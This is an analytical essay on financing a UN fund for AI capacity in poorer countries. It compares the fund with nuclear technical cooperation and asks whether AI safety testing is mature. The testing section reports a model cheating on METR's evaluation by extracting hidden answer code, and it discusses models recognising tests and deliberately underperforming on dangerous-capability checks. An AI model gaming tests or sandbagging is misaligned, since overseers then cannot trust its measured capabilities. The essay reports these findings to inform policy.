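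For simplicity, the Fund could copy the Agency's preference for mature techniques and pay only for applications with documented benefits. That would reduce unpleasant surprises and suit most clinics and farms. But it would exclude cyber defence, where older tools may be useless against new attacks, and delay any application that nobody has had the money to study. The Fund might apply the rule to most grants and keep a smaller sum, with shorter deadlines and more frequent tests, for the exceptions.

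None of these rules provides funding for tests after the Fund closes. Guterres wants it to close after a few years, but a clinic that opened its service in the third year would still need tests in the seventh. The Fund could gradually reduce its share while the ministry took over, or pay regional laboratories to test for several countries. The UN-supported network for AI capacity-building might provide some of these laboratories. It has 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). If neither the ministry nor a regional laboratory can promise to keep testing, the clinic would do better with a tool that needs less testing, such as a searchable copy of the national treatment guidelines.

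## Is there a science of AI safety testing ready to be taught?

Setting aside grant money for repeat tests helps only if the testers know how to run them. A medical physicist who trains abroad on an Agency fellowship brings home long-settled methods. AI testers have some settled methods but are still working out many others. An AI fund would need to know which methods are settled before paying anyone to teach them.

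### From a beam of gamma rays to a legal limit

A hospital can apply a radiation limit because physicists, epidemiologists and officials each hand the next group a finished result.

Physicists start by measuring the energy that radiation deposits in the body, in grays, or joules per kilogram of tissue. Alpha particles do more damage than gamma rays for the same energy, so each gray of them counts twenty times as much. Some organs also develop cancer more easily than others, so each organ has its own weight. The weighted total is the dose in sieverts. For example, if only the thyroid, which has a weight of 0.04, receives 10 milligrays of gamma rays, the dose is 0.4 millisieverts (mSv). A committee chose these weights and has sometimes revised them, but everyone uses the same ones.

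The hospital's meter then has to agree with everyone else's. National laboratories compare their standards with those of the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris. Calibration laboratories check their instruments against the national standards, and hospitals check their meters against the calibration laboratories' instruments. In the Agency's postal audit of radiotherapy beams, a hospital passes if the dose it states is within 5 per cent of the dose the laboratory measures.

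A reading in sieverts would mean little without evidence of how that dose affects people. Much of that evidence comes from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, where Japanese and American researchers have followed about 120,000 people since 1950, including some who were away when the bombs fell. The researchers worked out each survivor's dose from where they were and what shielded them, then counted cancers. They estimate that a person who received one gray at age 30 has about a 40 per cent higher risk of dying from a solid cancer at 70.

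The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which the General Assembly set up in 1955, reviews such studies but sets no dose limits. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity, recommends limits, which also requires judging how much risk a worker should have to bear. The IAEA and other international bodies write the recommendations into the safety standards, and governments write them into law. Under the standards, workers may receive an average of up to 20 mSv a year over five years, with a maximum of 50 mSv in any one year. The limit for members of the public is 1 mSv a year.

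Suppose a calibrated meter reads 5 microsieverts an hour at a technologist's desk, and she sits there for 2,000 hours a year. Her annual dose is 10 millisieverts, which is within the limit for workers. The ICRP estimates that a sievert adds roughly 4 percentage points to an adult worker's cancer risk, so a year at that desk adds about 1 in 2,500. The standards also require the hospital to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, so it should still move the desk if that is easy. A clerk who counted as a member of the public would reach his annual limit there after 200 hours.

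A student can learn this calculation in an afternoon without knowing how anyone reconstructed the doses at Hiroshima.

### Three scores for one model

AI testing has no common unit like the sievert, the unit of radiation dose. One of the better attempts to create one is METR's time horizon, which is based on task length. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

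In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way, but the model kept cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and its measurement depended heavily on how it scored those attempts.

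| How METR scores the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, which is its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The top of the middle interval is nearly six years of work, at 2,000 hours a year. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

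Each of METR's figures suits a different purpose, whereas two physicists with readings that far apart would send their meters for repair. A company that wants reliable code needs to know what the model can do within the rules, while a bank that fears an attack needs to know what it can do by any means, including cheating, because an attacker doesn't have to follow the rules.

A convention could solve part of the problem, as the committee's weights did for the sievert. If every tester counted cheating as failure, their numbers would at least be comparable. But testers would also have to catch the cheating, and METR thinks that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

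METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

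METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If future models appeared to misbehave much less, METR might worry more, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. In radiation protection, by contrast, a lower reading on a working meter means there is less radiation.

### Faulty tests, easy tests and models that notice

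SWE-bench is a widely used programming test built from real bug reports. A model writes a fix, and automatic checks are run to see whether it works. In 2024 OpenAI paid 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the problems, and they rejected about two-thirds as unclear or unfairly marked. OpenAI published 500 of the remaining problems as SWE-bench Verified, and companies competed on it for the next year and a half.

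In February 2026 OpenAI audited that version too, looking at the 138 problems that models most often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them had checks that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is at least 82 of the 500 problems, so correct solutions could have been marked wrong on about one problem in six. Leading models had also seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI could afford 93 reviewers for its earlier review, and that careful review still missed many faulty checks.

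FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, became too easy. The United Nations panel reports that the best score on Tiers 1 to 3 rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. On the harder Tier 4, the best model scored about 5 per cent when Epoch launched it in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A saturated test can't show which of two strong models is better. The corrections also mattered, because Epoch had addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems.

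These are tests of capability, and a health ministry does not need a model that can do research mathematics. But the tests that might reveal a dangerous capability work in much the same way. If a test of hacking skill has broken checks or is too easy, a government may overestimate or underestimate the risk.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested. The United Nations panel warns that a model that can recognise a test and deceive people might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, on instruction or of its own accord. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs would not solve this problem.

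The international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), has published some practical advice for testers. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells them to report when a model remarks that it is being tested, and to discuss how this might affect the result. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers are still working out how to measure that. Physicists never had to solve this problem for gamma rays, which have the same energy whether or not anyone is measuring them.

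### Institutions without measurements

The table compares the steps in radiation protection with what AI testing had by late 2026.

| Step | Radiation protection | AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | The sievert | Separate scores on many tests |
| Instruments | Meters that laboratories calibrate against shared standards | Test questions and automated graders, which testers check against human judgment |
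| Evidence of harm | Decades of records on people with known doses | Incident databases and case studies |
| Scientific review | UNSCEAR | The UN's scientific panel on AI |
| Recommendations | The ICRP's recommended limits | NAAIMES's advice on how to test, with no limits |
| Limits | IAEA standards and national laws | Mostly thresholds that developers set for themselves |

AI has institutions for the later steps but does not yet have the measurements they need. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, in July 2026. According to the report's web page, another is due in time for a global dialogue in New York in May 2027. The panel calls evaluation and measurement "critically underdeveloped" and the institutions that should provide independent assessments "embryonic". It also notes that developers define their own risk thresholds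 without standardised evaluation or external verification.

Evidence of harm may be the hardest part to supply. Nobody can say how many more break-ins to expect from a model with a 71-hour horizon than from one with an 11-hour horizon. The United Nations panel finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but says the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

AI also has no equivalent of the sievert, a unit of radiation dose that carries much the same risk in Gaborone as in Nagasaki. The harm from a model depends on the tools it can use, who uses it and what defences they meet. The panel concludes that testers should examine the whole deployed system, including its users, instead of the model alone. That is sensible, but it means a result from one country can't be assumed to hold in another.

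### Radiation protection started this way too

In 1920, most of the radiation column in that table would have been blank. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and experimenters reported burns within months. Clarence Dally, who worked with X-ray tubes for Thomas Edison, died of his injuries in 1904. An international congress of radiologists did not adopt a unit, the röntgen, until 1928, when it also created the committee that became the ICRP. In 1934, 39 years after the discovery, that committee recommended a limit of 0.2 röntgens a day. That is roughly 500 mSv over a working year, about 25 times the current limit for workers.

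The later figures also changed. In 1990 the ICRP lowered its limit for workers from 50 mSv a year to an average of 20 mSv a year, after researchers had revised their estimates of the bomb survivors' doses and followed the survivors' health for longer.

Scientists still disagree about the risks of low radiation doses. Exposure limits rest on the assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero. Below about 100 mSv, any extra cancers are hard to tell apart from the many that would occur anyway. Some researchers think the body repairs small amounts of damage, but a 2023 study of more than 300,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States supported the assumption. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the American nuclear regulator to reconsider that assumption.

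This history is a good reason for a fund not to wait until AI testing is mature. Hospitals protected their staff with lead, distance and shorter exposures long before anyone knew the risk per sievert. Those measures worked because they reduced the dose, whatever the risk turned out to be.

But AI testing may not mature in the same way, even given enough time. X-ray tubes produced the same kind of radiation in 1934 as in 1904, so researchers could keep adding to what they knew. People who disagree about the health effects of low doses still accept the same meter readings, whereas METR couldn't settle on a reading for GPT-5.6 Sol.

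### What a bilingual nurse can find

Testing one system for one job is much easier than measuring a frontier model. For example, the United Nations panel reports that machine translation to or from Tigrinya, which between 7 and 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A bilingual nurse could spot either mistake without any training in AI.

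The panel adds that a model's safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse, besides being weaker in such languages. In East Africa, for instance, a scam might use mobile money and a local language. The panel concludes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes use unless someone has adapted, constrained and tested them for the local language and culture.

Regulators already know how to assess narrow medical tools. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, 76 per cent of them in radiology, and Rost notes that its reviewers can still judge how well most of them work. None of the authorised devices used generative AI. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. According to the panel, the screening saved thousands of people's sight because a care network was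 already in place to treat the patients it identified. A good test of a screening service would therefore also count how many patients got treatment.

A chatbot is less predictable than an eye scanner, but the same kind of statistics applies. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often a fever service gives dangerous advice in Setswana. It draws 300 questions at random from those patients have asked, and two doctors mark every answer as safe or dangerous. If the true rate of dangerous answers were 1 per cent, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So if the doctors find none, the ministry can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent.

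At two minutes per answer, this takes each doctor ten hours. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the laboratory would need about 3,000 questions and 100 hours from each doctor.

In this small case, the ministry has most of what radiation protection has: a unit (dangerous answers per thousand), a way to measure it (two doctors who can check how often they agree) and a limit it can set itself. Test awareness should matter less, because the laboratory can, with the patients' consent, use real messages that look no different from the rest. The result applies only to that service and to questions like those in the sample, which is all the ministry was asking about.

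The doctors' time is the main cost, so laboratories will want another AI model to do some of the marking. *IndicSafe* (2026), a study of AI safety in South Asian languages, shows roughly how well that works. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether answers were safe, and 18 bilingual people checked a sample of 3,000. Agreement between the model and the people was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers consider this good and think many of the disagreements involved borderline cases. This level of agreement may be enough for comparing models, but a clinic would want a doctor to review the borderline cases.

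Automated graders also disagree with one another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a project for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, found that the pattern of disagreement changes with the type of harm and the safety criterion. NAAIMES recommends checking any automated grader against human judgments on a representative sample, which is cheaper than having people grade everything.

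### Joint tests in nine and ten languages

NAAIMES has tried these methods across countries. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) records that they ran joint testing exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, and later a third on AI agents. All three were meant more to improve testing methods than to rank models.

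*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain. Network members took questions about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards from three existing test sets. They translated or checked the questions in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu, and produced 6,000 new prompts. Singapore put the questions to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and an automated grader marked the answers.

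*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes an exercise to learn whether automated graders can replace people in grading models' answers in different languages. The results at first looked fairly similar across languages, but people who spoke the languages then read the answers and disagreed with the grader, especially in Telugu and Farsi. Without these readers, nobody would have noticed the problem. The readers also found room for disagreement within a single language and asked for more detailed marking rules.

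*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third exercise, in which every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity.

To test for fraud and leaks, the participants gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, which covered tricks such as phishing and impersonation. Some tasks were requests to do something harmful, and others were innocent requests that contained a trap, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a file or a password in one of the tweets the agent was meant to post.

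Averaged across languages, the larger model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks and the smaller one about 23 per cent. The participants failed agents for dangerous behaviour, but also for refusing an innocent task and, in some cases, for being unable to use their tools. In English, agents could not carry out about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks. The pass rate therefore reflects both dangerous behaviour and incompetence, and Seah and colleagues recommend measuring them separately.

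The numbers are also rough. If the 156 tasks were a random sample, a pass rate of 46 per cent would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The participants ran each test only once per model and language, and some translation errors broke the tools. The participants found no consistent pattern in which languages were safer.

Two other models served as automated graders. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human markers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The graders were usually too lenient. For example, they failed to flag a malicious request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. A laboratory in Nairobi that relied on such a grader could get perhaps a third of its verdicts wrong.

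One agent was asked to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number. It did so and added that people should use "such simulations" responsibly, apparently having detected that the test wasn't real. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such remarks in English and attributed many of them to unrealistic tools.

In the cybersecurity half, the participants gave two models hacking puzzles and ten attempts at each. On the easier set, one model had mixed results on 57 per cent of the puzzles, solving them on some attempts but not others, and the other model had mixed results on 49 per cent. A single attempt at one of those puzzles is therefore weak evidence of whether the model can solve it. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Doubling the computing allowed for each attempt hardly helped the model that kept running out, because it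 was using the computing unproductively.

A new laboratory could learn from these results immediately. It should have native speakers check the grader, separate refusals from failures, and repeat tests about five times before trusting a score. Other models may need a different number of repeats, but the laboratory could run a small trial first to see how much its own results vary.

### What the network's guide leaves out

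NAAIMES turned some of this experience into its first guide to good practice in July 2026. The guide is for independent testers who use existing tests with automatic marking. It begins with the purpose of the test and exactly what it should measure, then covers how to choose and run one.

Some of the guide's advice is specific enough to teach in a course. Testers often adjust their instructions to get the best out of a model, and may end up with instructions that work only on the questions they used. The guide recommends splitting the questions into three separate groups: a handful to explore, typically 70 to 80 per cent to adjust the instructions, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score. The network calls mixing these groups one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The guide also recommends keeping full records, reading what the model did in failed or strange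 cases, and reporting how uncertain the result is.

The guide builds on a draft from the network's American institute that NIST (2026) released for public comment. So even the settled part of the subject is only a few months old, although the statistical methods behind it are much older.

The guide does not explain how to build a new test or interpret the results, and a laboratory working in Setswana would have to do both. It also does not cover testing agents, trying to break safeguards, measuring how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or measuring whether AI makes a person more able to cause harm. Testers of frontier models need all of these skills, and many also need deeper access to the models than an ordinary customer gets.

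The members are working on some of the gaps. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that in early 2026 they agreed on the need to test whole AI systems as well as models, but not on how to do it. By July, Singapore's institute had published advice on how to test whole systems, and the members planned to turn to agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The French institute had written advice for testers short of money and staff. A small laboratory could already follow its recommendations to ask first which decision a test will inform, and to start with a light test to see whether a deeper one is worth doing.

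### Two kinds of testing to pay for

A fund with a single budget for testing would be paying for both teaching known methods and research. The known methods include drawing a sample, having native speakers mark answers, checking an automated grader and testing one system on one clinical or public task. People could teach these in poorer countries next year, and the fund could judge the results by whether laboratories use them properly.

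Testing agents, detecting hidden abilities and linking test scores to real harm are still research problems. If the fund copied the Agency's preference for mature techniques, it would pay for none of this work. That would be reasonable for the most expensive research on frontier models, since rich countries have more reason to do it and better access to the models. But it would be a mistake to exclude research on local languages and local kinds of fraud, because few others will do it. Kenya's ten tasks are a small example of what local testers can add. A tester in Nairobi would help develop the methods, unlike a physicist on a nuclear fellowship, who mostly learns established ones.

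The difference also affects what the fund can require. For a fever service, it can set a pass mark, such as fewer than 1 dangerous answer in 100, because a laboratory knows how to check that. For an agent that books appointments and pays suppliers, a pass mark would not mean much yet. The fund could instead require the recipient to run an agreed test, publish the result with its uncertainty, and limit what the agent can do by itself. Lead and distance protected early X-ray workers in a similar way. A hospital may not know how often an agent would accept a fraudulent invoice, but it can require a clerk to approve every payment.

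## Who would pay without a bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's?

Building AI capacity means paying salaries for years, including those of the clerks who approve payments and the doctors who check a chatbot's answers. In the poorest countries, much of that money would have to come from abroad. Rich states have funded nuclear assistance since the late 1950s, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most of the countries they help have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Donors to a Global Fund for AI would get no comparable promise.

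### The exchange of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. Every other member gives up such weapons under Article II and accepts IAEA safeguards under Article III. In return, Article IV confirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology and obliges members "in a position to do so" to help develop its uses, with consideration for the needs of poorer regions. Article VI also requires members to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and many states without nuclear weapons think the five nuclear-armed members have neglected this duty.

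The treaty gave donors a promise they badly wanted, that other countries would not acquire nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Technical cooperation became one of the main ways for rich states to show that they were keeping their side of the bargain. Hillary Clinton, then the American secretary of state, promised $50 million over five years for the International Atomic Energy Agency's peaceful work at the treaty's 2010 review conference.

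But the treaty can't be the only reason donors pay. The Agency's assistance began about a decade before the treaty, when donors wanted customers for their reactors and friends in the Cold War. Countries outside the treaty can also get help. Pakistan never signed it and has nuclear weapons, yet its current programme with the Agency runs until 2031. An AI fund could therefore start without a bargain like the treaty's, as nuclear assistance did.

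The treaty made the help harder to stop. Its members review it roughly every five years, and recipients can complain then that donors are neglecting Article IV. Donors also need the recipients' agreement on other matters. In 2003, when the United States and others wanted more money for inspection, the Agency's Board approved it in a package that also raised the target for technical cooperation.

### A voluntary contribution that governments treat as a bill

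Member states must pay into the Agency's regular budget, which covers inspection, safety work and most of the staff. Payments into the Technical Cooperation Fund, which buys equipment, fellowships and expert visits, are voluntary. Each year the General Conference, where all members sit, sets a target for the fund, and each state has an indicative share of that target based largely on its national income. The "rate of attainment" is the payments received divided by the target.

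The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024) gives the 2025 target as €98 million. A country with a 1 per cent share would therefore be asked for €980,000, but would not be obliged to pay it. By the end of 2025, contributions had reached 99.6 per cent of the target, or about €97.6 million, according to a statement to the Board by the G-77 and China (2026), the main bloc of developing countries.

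Few voluntary funds do so well, probably in part because some governments hardly treat the money as voluntary. Global Affairs Canada's *International Atomic Energy Agency Technical Cooperation Fund 2026* records a payment of C$3.93 million as a "voluntary assessed contribution" that fulfils Canada's financial obligations. Rich members also have by far the largest shares, so the payment rate can be high even when many countries give nothing. In 2024, 111 of the 177 members paid their whole share, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing, according to the IAEA.

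The compulsory budget is in more trouble, even though member states are legally required to pay into it. The nuclear-news commentary *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) blames late payments by the United States and China, which together account for 45 per cent of the budget. The Agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned in June 2026 that the Agency could not meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon.

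The high rate of attainment has not settled the argument over technical cooperation either, because donors have a large say in the target. They paid 99.6 per cent of what they had agreed to pay, but that may be less than the programme needs. The target rose by only 2 per cent between 2024 and 2025. The Board regularly approves projects that the fund can't afford, marks them with a footnote and leaves them unfunded until a donor comes forward. This "extrabudgetary" money comes on top of a donor's share and usually goes to projects the donor likes. The G-77 and China complained that it fell in 2025 while the number of recipients was growing, and that the programme's resources were still not "sufficient, assured and predictable".

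Article IV can't resolve the dispute because it doesn't specify an amount. The bloc sees transferring nuclear technology as the Agency's main function, while many donors value the Agency mostly for its inspectors. WAM's *World is moving with great optimism towards peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Guterres was still asking members for predictable funding through the Technical Cooperation Fund. He also wants the same donors to start another fund.

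### What could AI recipients promise?

A country gives up something valuable only if it could otherwise have had it. Sweden, for example, had spent years on nuclear weapons research when it signed the treaty. Nobody would pay a country without reliable electricity to promise never to train a frontier model, because it couldn't train one anyway.

The contrast with nuclear assistance is limited, because most of the countries that the Agency helps could not have built a bomb in 1968 either. Jamaica's signature mattered mainly because a country like Sweden would find it harder to refuse a rule that applied to everyone. Some poor countries also became more capable later. South Korea signed the treaty in 1968, but by the early 1970s its government was secretly working towards a bomb, and it ratified only in 1975, under foreign pressure. Donors were paying partly to guard against countries that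 might later become able to build a bomb.

Recipients of AI funding could also offer funders some protection in return. A country with cheap hydroelectric power might promise not to host companies seeking to avoid another country's safety rules when training frontier models. That promise would be worth little now, since few countries have strict rules to avoid. It would be worth more if states adopted the multilateral framework that Guterres wants, or a chip agreement like Belfield's.

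Other promises would be useful sooner. A recipient could report serious AI incidents and let foreign investigators see the logs of servers used in attacks. It could publish its test results so that developers could learn how their models fail in Setswana. Its government could support the framework, which would have little influence without the poorer states that make up most of the UN's membership.

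Donors would probably welcome incident reports, published tests and knowledge of local languages, but these give them less reason to pay than the nuclear bargain does. Recipients have good reasons of their own to report incidents and publish tests, and a developer that wants to know about Setswana can hire speakers directly. Recipients also have little leverage, because most donors would barely be affected if one left an AI agreement. When a country leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003, other governments have to worry that it will build a bomb.

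### Why donors might give anyway

Guterres mostly appeals to commercial interest. According to the United Nations in India, he said in New Delhi that the $3 billion he was seeking was less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, and that wider use of AI would benefit "the businesses building AI". His 2025 report calls capacity-building an investment rather than charity, arguing that neglected regions will become new markets. He suggests that companies could supply services at cost, or below the market price, in exchange for access to those markets and to local talent.

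This might not work because, as Guterres writes in the same report, returns in the two lowest tiers of AI maturity are often too low, given the risk, to attract enough private investment. The Fund is for countries in these tiers, and investors already avoid them in other industries. In 2025 the least developed countries received $43 billion of the world's $1.6 trillion in foreign direct investment, or less than 3 per cent, according to Arab News' *Poorest nations missing out on AI and clean energy investment boom* (2026).

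Companies also have a reason to let others pay. Suppose, using invented figures, that each dollar in the AI fund eventually earns AI companies two dollars of profit, spread evenly over twenty companies. Together, the companies would gain by filling the fund. But a company that gives a dollar gets back only ten cents, and if it gives nothing, it still gets ten cents from every dollar the others give. The Agency's indicative shares don't remove this temptation, but they set out what each government ought to pay and let everyone see who hasn't paid. The AI fund has no such shares, for companies or for states.

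The AI incidents of 2026 give donors a more urgent motive. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. An agent or a criminal could use a badly protected network in one country to attack another, so a donor may protect itself by paying for incident response abroad. But the agents behind the best-known incidents came from American laboratories, and a government worried about those agents would do better to improve the laboratories' controls than to fund coding courses in Malawi. Self-protection gives donors a reason to pay for incident teams and local testing, both missing from Guterres's core list.

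Developing countries argue mainly from fairness. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that these countries should not be just users of technology from elsewhere or recipients of standards they had little part in shaping, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). Guterres compared AI with climate change, where poor countries also bear risks they did little to create.

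Climate finance is a fair test of this motive. In 2009 rich countries promised to provide and raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development found that they first reached that sum in 2022. So an appeal to fairness can produce a lot of money, though in this case it came two years late. But rich countries made the promise in a negotiation where they wanted developing countries to limit their own emissions, which gave developing countries some bargaining power. President Trump told the General Assembly that people were vastly exaggerating the risks of AI, so an appeal to shared responsibility is unlikely to persuade his government.

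### How to raise $3 billion

In 2024, UN members asked for voluntary financing options and stressed investment by the private sector and philanthropy, according to the United Nations. Guterres therefore had no power to propose a tax or compulsory dues. His July 2025 report proposes financing the Fund mainly through voluntary gifts from governments and foundations, and offers several ways to add to them.

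| Source | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and foundations | They give grants to a pooled fund | They can stop whenever they like |
| Technology companies | They donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of their transactions | Each can leave it to the others |
| Cryptocurrency exchanges and similar services | They donate a small amount per transaction | Trading rises and falls sharply |
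| Development banks | They lend alongside the Fund's grants | Poor countries have to repay loans |
| Bond investors | They pay at once, and donors repay them over many years | Donors must first make binding pledges |
| Creditors | They cancel debt if the debtor invests an equivalent sum in AI capacity | The debtor must find that sum at home |
| Private investors in local AI companies | Grants cover part of their risk | The country needs some AI capacity first |

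The technology companies' contribution rate is so low that it needs an enormous base. To raise $3 billion at the highest rate, companies would have to contribute on $6 trillion of transactions. Over three years that is $2 trillion a year, about the combined annual revenue of Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. At the lowest rate, the base would have to be five times larger. "Transactions" could mean more than revenue, since Amazon also handles sales by other merchants, but the Fund would still need nearly all the largest companies to take part.

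Guterres compares the idea with the airline ticket charge that supports Unitaid, a global health agency. But France and other governments imposed that charge by law, so an airline couldn't leave its competitors to pay. Even so, the charge has raised less since 2006 (over $2.5 billion) than the target for the AI fund's first few years.

The bonds would copy a scheme for vaccines, in which governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years. The World Bank turns the pledges into bonds for investors, so the vaccine alliance Gavi can spend the money immediately. The scheme nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. It brings forward money that governments have already promised, so it can't replace willing donors. It also suits vaccines better than chips, because a child vaccinated this year is still protected when a donor makes its last payment, while a data centre funded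 this way would need new chips long before then.

By early December 2026 no government, foundation or company had publicly named a sum for the Fund, as far as press coverage of the Bridgetown summit shows. Member states have responded more readily to Guterres's request for a network of AI training and research centres, which they can run at home with their own staff. The Fund may depend on donations from several billionaires, although Guterres also warned in New Delhi against leaving AI's future "to the whims of a few billionaires" (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026).

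Larger sums have been announced elsewhere. In 2025 a summit in Rwanda resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund for Africa. Guterres points out that several such announcements came without a clear source of money. He adds that even if the fund covered all of Africa, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might get nothing from any of the recent offers.

At about $1.15 to the euro, the Technical Cooperation Fund's target for 2025 was worth some $113 million. Spread over four years, Guterres's $3 billion AI fund would spend nearly seven times as much annually, and filling the nuclear fund has taken a treaty, a table of shares and decades of habit. The $3 billion is still tiny next to the industry's own spending. Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, according to Fortune. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of the AI fund in five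 days and of the nuclear fund's annual target in less than five hours.

The comparison with Amazon shows that the money exists, but not that anyone will give it, because Amazon expects its data centres to make a profit. The comparison with the Technical Cooperation Fund is a better guide to what governments will do, and it suggests that even $1 billion, the lower end of Guterres's original range, would be ambitious.

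### Offers from China, America and the Gulf

Governments that hesitate to pay the UN are willing to pay for their own AI programmes, because they can choose which countries to help and take the credit.

China has put the most effort into the diplomacy. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based there, and offered to share China's experience and products, particularly with the Global South. In 2024, the UN General Assembly passed a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes how China worked with developing countries on the Global Digital Compact and promoted strict sovereignty and non-interference. Guterres spoke at the July 2026 Shanghai conference, which President Xi Jinping also attended, according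 to Global Issues.

The American offer is a sales programme. In his executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, also of July 2025, President Trump told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages for foreign buyers. Each package must include chips, data storage, cloud services, models, applications and security measures. Federal agencies can help the chosen groups with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Trump's stated aims are to keep American technology in the lead and to make other countries less dependent on technology from America's adversaries.

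The US government has shown no similar enthusiasm for the UN's plans. The NYU Center on International Cooperation reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said at the Security Council in September 2026 that talks between countries about AI must not turn into "global governance". A fund with safety conditions would probably count as global governance, though one that mainly taught skills might not.

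Smaller states can compete too. In November 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion programme for AI in Africa, which by itself equals the lower end of Guterres's range. Emirati organisations are also trying to attract philanthropists. Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026) describes a white paper that the Emirates Foundation and others launched in New York. The white paper lists independent evaluation among the things philanthropy should pay for because commercial investors won't. Independent evaluation is closer to a safety component than anything in the UN's plan.

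### Do rival donors weaken safety conditions?

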